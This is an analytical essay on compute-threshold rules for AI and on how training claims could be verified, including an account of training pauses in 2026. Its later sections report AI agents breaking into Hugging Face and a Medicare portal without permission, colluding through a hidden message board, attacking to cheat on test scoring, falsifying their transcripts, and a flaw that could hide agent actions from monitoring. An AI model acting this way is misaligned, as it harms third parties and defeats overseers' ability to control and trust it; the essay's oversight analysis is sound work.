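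Until Commerce wrote more detailed definitions, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the figure was 10²³. A cluster counted if it sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. In H100 chips, that is

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000.

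The 100,000 H100s that xAI had running in Memphis in July 2024 would have fallen about 1% short of the order's threshold. But the order did not specify a number format, and with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each chip's peak speed, the same machine would have reached nearly twice the threshold.

With both kinds of report, Commerce could have roughly checked whether the declared training runs accounted for a cluster's computing capacity. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 35% utilisation for a quarter of a year, performs about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for two reportable runs and most of a third. If the developer using it declared no runs, Commerce would have had a reason to ask how the chips were being used. There could have been an innocent explanation, since developers also use chips to run experiments and serve customers. But the two reports would often have come from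 different companies, because developers often use clusters they don't own.

The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the order only required a proposal, and Ansari concedes that nobody has tested such reports against a developer trying to evade them.

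### The Commerce Department's proposal

Commerce began with a compulsory survey, which it issued on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reporting. Under the proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2024), the process would have worked like this:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau if it is carrying out a run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or plans to do so within six months.
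2. The bureau sends questions about training, security, weights and test results. The company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company that stops this kind of work confirms that it has nothing to report for seven more quarters.

The proposal also set rules for counting. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third would count as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting them as one. Cluster owners would have to ignore *sparsity*, a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the speeds in Nvidia's data sheets. The bureau also dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre, so machines in several linked buildings could count as one cluster, and it raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second.

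The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering its questions would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for businesses that spend billions of dollars on compute.

The Defense Production Act allows the government to check a company's answers by inspecting its records and premises and taking sworn testimony, but the proposal relied on emails and written answers. The developer itself would have supplied the number of operations. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a submission from an AI policy institute, asked the bureau to let individual employees and third parties report voluntarily as well. This would have allowed an engineer who knew of an undeclared run to tell the government directly.

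### What companies reported

Almost nothing from the reports is public. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large clusters. It doesn't name the companies, say how many there were or give any figure for operations. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The reports may have been useful to officials, but nobody outside the government can judge how complete or accurate they were.

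Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among the cancelled measures. Commerce had not finalised its proposal by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A later president could demand similar reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

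Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages developers of advanced models to give the government access 30 days before public release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order rules out any requirement for a licence or advance approval, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight. Because the access is tied to public release, it does little about models that a company keeps for its own use.

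### Two ways to count operations

A threshold needs a method of counting, and Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to try both of the usual ones.

By the hardware method, the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta reported, at roughly 40% utilisation, come to

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations

By the parameter method, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data come to

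6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight for each token. When the model processes a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

The hardware total is 16% higher, perhaps because the chip-hours include restarts and later stages of training. A gap that size matters only for models near the threshold. A developer whose run comes to 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations by one method could get 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the other, and can choose between them if the law does not prescribe a method.

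The choice of which operations to count matters more with reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on that attempt takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts, keeps the best and trains on it, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token kept. A developer that counted only the training step would declare 6, less than a quarter of the total.

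### How quickly a developer reaches the threshold

The time a run needs to reach 10²⁶ operations depends on the number of chips. With 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, it is

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.35) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A fleet of that size would need about two days.

| | 10²⁵ operations (EU) | 10²⁶ operations (US laws) |
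|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 4.6 hours | 1.9 days |
| Cost at $2 per H100-hour | $16 million | $160 million |

In practice, OpenAI could not do this in two days, because its chips are spread over many sites and about half of them serve users. The time also depends on utilisation, which usually ranges from 20% to 60%. The cluster of 100,000 chips would take 58 days at 20% and 19 days at 60%.

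Even so, a run of 10²⁶ operations has become ordinary for the largest developers. As recently as September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But $160 million is about 0.3% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Quarterly reporting also made more sense when such runs took months. Now a developer with a large enough cluster could plan a run the day after one deadline and finish it before the next.

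### The laws in California, New York and the EU

The table sets the revoked federal order beside the three laws that have followed it. In all of them the developer does the counting.

| | What counts towards the threshold | Who receives the number | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Operations used to train the model | Commerce, in confidence | Commerce, through questions and, in principle, inspection |
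| California's SB 53 | The original run and all later modifications | No one, as a matter of routine | The state attorney general, in an enforcement case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Operations used to train the model | No one, as a matter of routine | The state attorney general, in an enforcement case |
| EU AI Act | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | The European Commission | The Commission, through documents and evaluations |

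In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would on its own. The Commerce proposal applied to any single "training run", so a developer could have argued that these were two runs and that it had nothing to report.

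California requires developers that cross its compute threshold to publish safety information, but not to declare the training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that large developers must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute extends this duty to models they use only internally. The state can therefore learn a good deal about risk without seeing how many operations a training run used.

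Outsiders can't be sure which models the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claims that no current model meets the threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above the current generation. That cannot be right, because Llama 3.1 405B came within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024. Mid-range values from Epoch AI's estimates also imply that GPT-4.5 took about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming 35% utilisation. A public register of declared runs would settle such disagreements, but neither state has one.

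New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive developers' safety and security reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Before deploying a new model, developers must also publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions.

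The New York legislature weakened the act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of a run at the threshold. The legislature also changed the test for which developers count as "large" and face the fuller duties, from compute to annual revenue above $500 million, as in California. A well-funded laboratory with no products would escape those duties however large its training runs were.

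The act imposes no duties on companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York therefore gets no second account of a training run from the company that owns the chips. Such an account was the most useful part of the cluster reports under Biden's order.

The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk of harm on a large scale. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. The operation count includes computation intended to improve the model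 before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, ask for access to the source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To check whether a developer has declared too little, the Commission could, for example, ask for records of both chip-hours and training data and compare the results of the two methods of counting.

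Those records would still come from the developer. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every run. Developers can also split a run between several cloud providers, so that no single provider sees all of it.

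### Whether the threshold finds the right models

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They argue that training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. Tests for dangerous abilities measure more directly what regulators care about, but someone has to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler would use compute only for that initial selection, because they think it is too imperfect a measure of risk to determine what safeguards a model needs.

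Sara Hooker objects even to this limited use of compute thresholds as governments have designed it. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B from 2023. By the parameter method, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, roughly five times as many. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Omaar also objected, on behalf of a technology think tank, to Commerce's use of compute thresholds.

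Evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, adds relatively little to a count of operations because it uses chips inefficiently. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible under Denain and Wu's assumptions, 100,000 H100s running for 33 days perform only 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations. For the same rent, a developer could complete a pre-training run that reaches the threshold, with more than three times as many operations.

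Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Under a compute threshold set between the two, regulators would have given closer attention to GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable.

A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model on visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with a modest amount of compute and 87.5% with about 172 times as much. Both tests used the same weights, so the model's legal status would have been the same in each.

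Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a level that took 10²⁶ operations to reach when Biden signed his order would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in November 2026, below even the EU's threshold. V3, a model the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most of DeepSeek's own tests.

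None of this quite refutes Heim and Koessler, because the developers with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too. They will probably keep producing the most capable models, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations still identifies those developers. It is much worse at identifying a less well-funded developer that builds a dangerously capable model a year or two later. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

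Legislators could more easily close the gap for specialised models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models designed for general use, so a model trained purely to design proteins falls outside both laws, whatever its size. Biden's order set a lower threshold for biology models, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a little over three days.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold, but the act contains no formula for doing so. According to Ansari, training compute for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

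## The training pauses of 2026 and what outsiders could check

None of these laws requires a developer to say when it has stopped a training run. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer and autumn of 2026 that they had paused some of theirs. The pauses followed break-ins by the companies' AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems without permission.

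A company that says it has paused training is claiming that certain chips stopped doing certain work for a period. To check this, an outsider would need to know which runs stopped, on what dates, and what the chips did instead.

### What OpenAI said it stopped

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. According to its August statement on its new monitoring, the company immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited setup, then cleared the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", and announced this on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for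 two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the same pause more loosely, as covering "certain frontier training", some of it for Astra. OpenAI had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The August wording covers only models meant for release, but an unreleased research model, which OpenAI dealt with separately, carried out most of the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that staff reported all work on that family of models shut down by 23 July. On 29 July the company found and shut down another version from the same family, which had little traffic. OpenAI's list of what it had stopped was therefore incomplete for six days during a company-wide response.

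A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Training had apparently been running for three weeks before the public heard about it.

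### What Anthropic said it stopped

Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. After the incidents, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Both had resumed by the end of August. It also paused for "several weeks" its higher-risk reinforcement learning *environments*, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector of misbehaviour. Anthropic didn't say how many environments it had paused, on which dates, or how much compute they normally used.

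The same post describes two other measures that were separate from this pause. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, during which staff found problems in more than 10% of them. The post does not say that training stopped during the freeze. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training and reinforcement learning to safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports these moves alongside the summer pauses, but Anthropic dates the security drive to early April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

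### What an outsider could have seen

| Work that stopped | Stated length | Last reported status | Who outside might have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, no dates | Resumed in August, at first on a smaller scale | Cloud companies, if chips went idle |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted | Cloud companies, if they were holding chips for it |
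| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October | Cloud companies, if chips went idle |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August | The testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August | Probably nobody |

No independent body appears to have confirmed any of these pauses. The testers were in the best position to do so, because they would have known from their own records when their access stopped. In August a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The official's statement doesn't confirm that any training stopped. The length of the delay is also hard to judge, since it was unclear when OpenAI had meant to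 release the model.

A data centre that shuts down completely is comparatively easy to spot, because it draws little power and gives off little heat. A partial pause is harder to spot, because the company can use the chips for other work. Anthropic, for example, shares its chips across all workloads and is short of capacity, so if it stops some training, it can use those chips to serve customers the same day. Reinforcement learning and serving customers look much alike from outside.

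Cost is another reason to keep the chips busy. Suppose the training that OpenAI paused for two weeks normally used a tenth of the company's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The pause would have freed

174,000 chips × 336 hours ≈ 58 million chip-hours,

which would cost about $117 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI would have had to be very cautious, or very short of other work, to leave that capacity unused. If it did, electricity use across all its sites would have fallen by less than 10%, because idle chips still draw some power. A change of that size would be easy to miss.

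The paused work might also have been too small to count under a compute threshold. At 10% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, 58 million chip-hours amount to about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in California and New York. Outsiders would have a better chance of checking the largest planned run. If OpenAI had reserved a whole campus for it and left the chips idle, a power meter on the site might have shown the pause. To check everything else, a verifier would need the company's records of which job ran on which chip, and some assurance that the records were complete.

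Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the length of a pause matters less than what the company does with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. On that view, the main question is whether the safeguards were good enough when the chips started again, and even perfect proof that the chips had stopped would not answer it.

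There is a little outside evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for an industry-wide slowdown. Both companies have since promised to admit outside evaluators, who might provide part of that mechanism.

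### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers worked in OpenAI's offices that summer, but they were there to study the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract to METR. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

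At least one of these visits overlapped with OpenAI's two-week pause if the pause fell between 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, and 18 August, when it announced the pause. But the investigators had agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one added at OpenAI's request. The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what fixes it planned, so checking the pause was not part of their job.

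OpenAI gave them two main sets of records:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each showing what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it went
- a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, with more than 70,000 messages and files

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a far broader set. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked even its own researchers from using that model.

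To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Compute accounting also relies on comparing two records that should match, but this check was weaker because both records came from OpenAI. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications the investigators found were only minor tests, but they could not rule out something larger.

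They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them, hoping to cheat, and less to steal the answers.

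Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too long to read, even though agents running on that same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described misconduct too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* except a broad description of the terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by the report's findings, but admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders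 in after future incidents. A reader commenting online objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

The investigators could examine only a short period, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. It excluded unauthorised activity in May and a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR says an investigation covering root causes could take weeks or months, according to The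 Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How long OpenAI took to find out

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI took much longer to discover this break-in than to discover the Hugging Face attack.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
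|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its own agents | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to discovery | 9 | up to 54 |
| Days from break-in to notification | 9 | 83 |

OpenAI had been missing warnings for longer than the nine days. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance at the time.

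Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own systems only after a separate alert about them on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face also gave the public early details of the attack. It published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post, Fortune (2026) reports.

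The Medicare case had no such victim to raise the alarm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which describes documents the Australian government released in November, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. Four weeks later the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

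In June, OpenAI's staff traced the strange activity to a particular test and knew that the agents were exchanging messages, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led it to act sooner. These delays are therefore poor evidence that OpenAI doesn't know which jobs its chips are running. If a verifier had asked OpenAI to declare its workloads that week, it could have honestly answered "cybersecurity evaluation", and the verifier could have confirmed that this matched the chips' activity and still missed the problem.

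Investigating incidents after they happen takes a lot of compute. Information Age reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 GPUs and spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. That is about $3 per GPU-hour, a plausible price for recent chips. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

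Detection may have become faster. Kwon told the hearing on 6 October that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it had reported a break-in affecting the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. But in a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

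## A design for verifying training runs in six layers

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, they decided what to disclose, and nobody outside the companies could confirm which work had stopped. Baker and colleagues set out a system for checking such claims without relying on the operator's word. They designed it for treaties between rival states, so they assume that a chip designer, a cloud company and an AI developer might all cooperate to deceive the verifier. A national regulator would face an easier task and could use most of the same methods. The design draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. RAND, an American research institute, released it in July 2025 without formal peer review. Much of the equipment it calls for does not exist yet.

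### What the verifier has to establish

The verifier needs to reach four conclusions:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work complied with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
4. No large data centre, or big scattered collection of chips, stayed hidden.

An operator who wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest of these checks. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching any of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the operator will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system will have a 30% chance of catching the violation.

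A developer that says it has paused training is claiming that something did not happen, so the last two conclusions are the important ones. A verifier who checked only the work OpenAI had listed in July would have missed the version of its research model that kept running until the 29th. The system Baker and colleagues propose might well have missed it too, because that version had little traffic. They limit their design to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would intrude on ordinary computer users, and small violations are hard to tell from measurement error.

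### Six sources of evidence

The design has six *layers*. Each could in principle support all four conclusions by itself, and a verifier would use several in case one failed.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the verifier has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Code, data and weights on the chip itself | The companies that design and make the chips | On sale in early forms, probably not secure enough |
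| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The makers of the taps and of the computers that analyse the data | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | The makers of the sensors and of a separate cluster for re-running work | Power meters exist, but converting readings to operations is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Employees who know about a violation | Could start soon |
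| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips in what employees say | Its own interviewers' ability to notice a lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications, computer systems | The intelligence agency | Already in use between states |

The chip is the best place to observe a computation, because everything the job uses passes through it. A chip with *secure boot* starts only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign a certificate recording which code and data produced each model. But the operator owns the chip and has unlimited time to tamper with it, and protections of this kind have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair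 a hardware flaw after manufacture, so fixing one may mean replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, about a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems, since the verifier can vet them separately and fit them to chips already in use. A *network tap* copies part of the traffic between machines. Links between chips carry terabytes a second, and Nvidia's are proprietary, so tapping them would require new hardware. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but their traffic reveals less of the computation. Even there, recording everything could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so a tap would have to save random samples. Nobody has a reliable way to work out from those samples which program the cluster ran.

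Sensors are simpler and reveal less. A power meter shows how hard a chip is working, and the verifier has to judge whether the declared jobs explain the reading. One sensor per chip would give the smallest error but require millions of devices, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The other layers rely on the many people needed to build a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not counting most of the staff who build and run the data centres. To protect anyone who wants to report a violation, they suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the company's declarations against what they know of their own work, on a computer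 that both sides guard. Interviewers would ask everyone similar questions and look for inconsistent answers.

Employees can reveal facts that power meters and other instruments can't detect. For example, former staff and others close to OpenAI's Superalignment team revealed that it had received far less than a fifth of the company's compute. But employees can report only what they know about and recognise as wrong. A company could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more engineering.

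National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the operator's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. But they are poorly suited to auditing American companies at home, because the law tightly restricts domestic spying.

### Fingerprints of a training run

The design builds on the proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) to inspect a random sample of chips. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of them. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would briefly pause the chip, copy the weights in its memory and compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes. The operator would keep the copy, and the verifier would need only the hash.

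Later, the operator would have to show which training run produced those weights. A snapshot of the piece on a single chip can identify the run because it contains millions of numbers or more, and another run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones.

Sampling makes this affordable. Suppose a rule forbids runs above 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, and a company owns 100,000 H100s. Snapshots from before a run passes the limit prove nothing, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculates the odds of catching a run that goes on to double the limit:

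1. At peak speed, the forbidden half of the run needs about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of the company's total.
2. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one.
3. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence.
4. The chance that 63 random chips all lack evidence is 0.964⁶³, or about 10%.

About 63 inspections a month would give a 90% chance of catching the run. Real training never reaches peak speed, so it would use more chips and be easier to catch. Smaller runs are much harder to find. With the same 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

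Shavit also estimated the effort for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. All of this assumes that the verifier knows about every chip and that tampering leaves visible marks.

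### Checking one declared run

A fingerprint is useful only if the verifier can test the operator's account of how the weights came about. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out a way to do this without repeating the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the dataset and uses it to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
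2. During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, complete copies of the weights, at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier a *training transcript*, which contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints.
5. The verifier picks some segments at random, and others because the cheap tests looked odd. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

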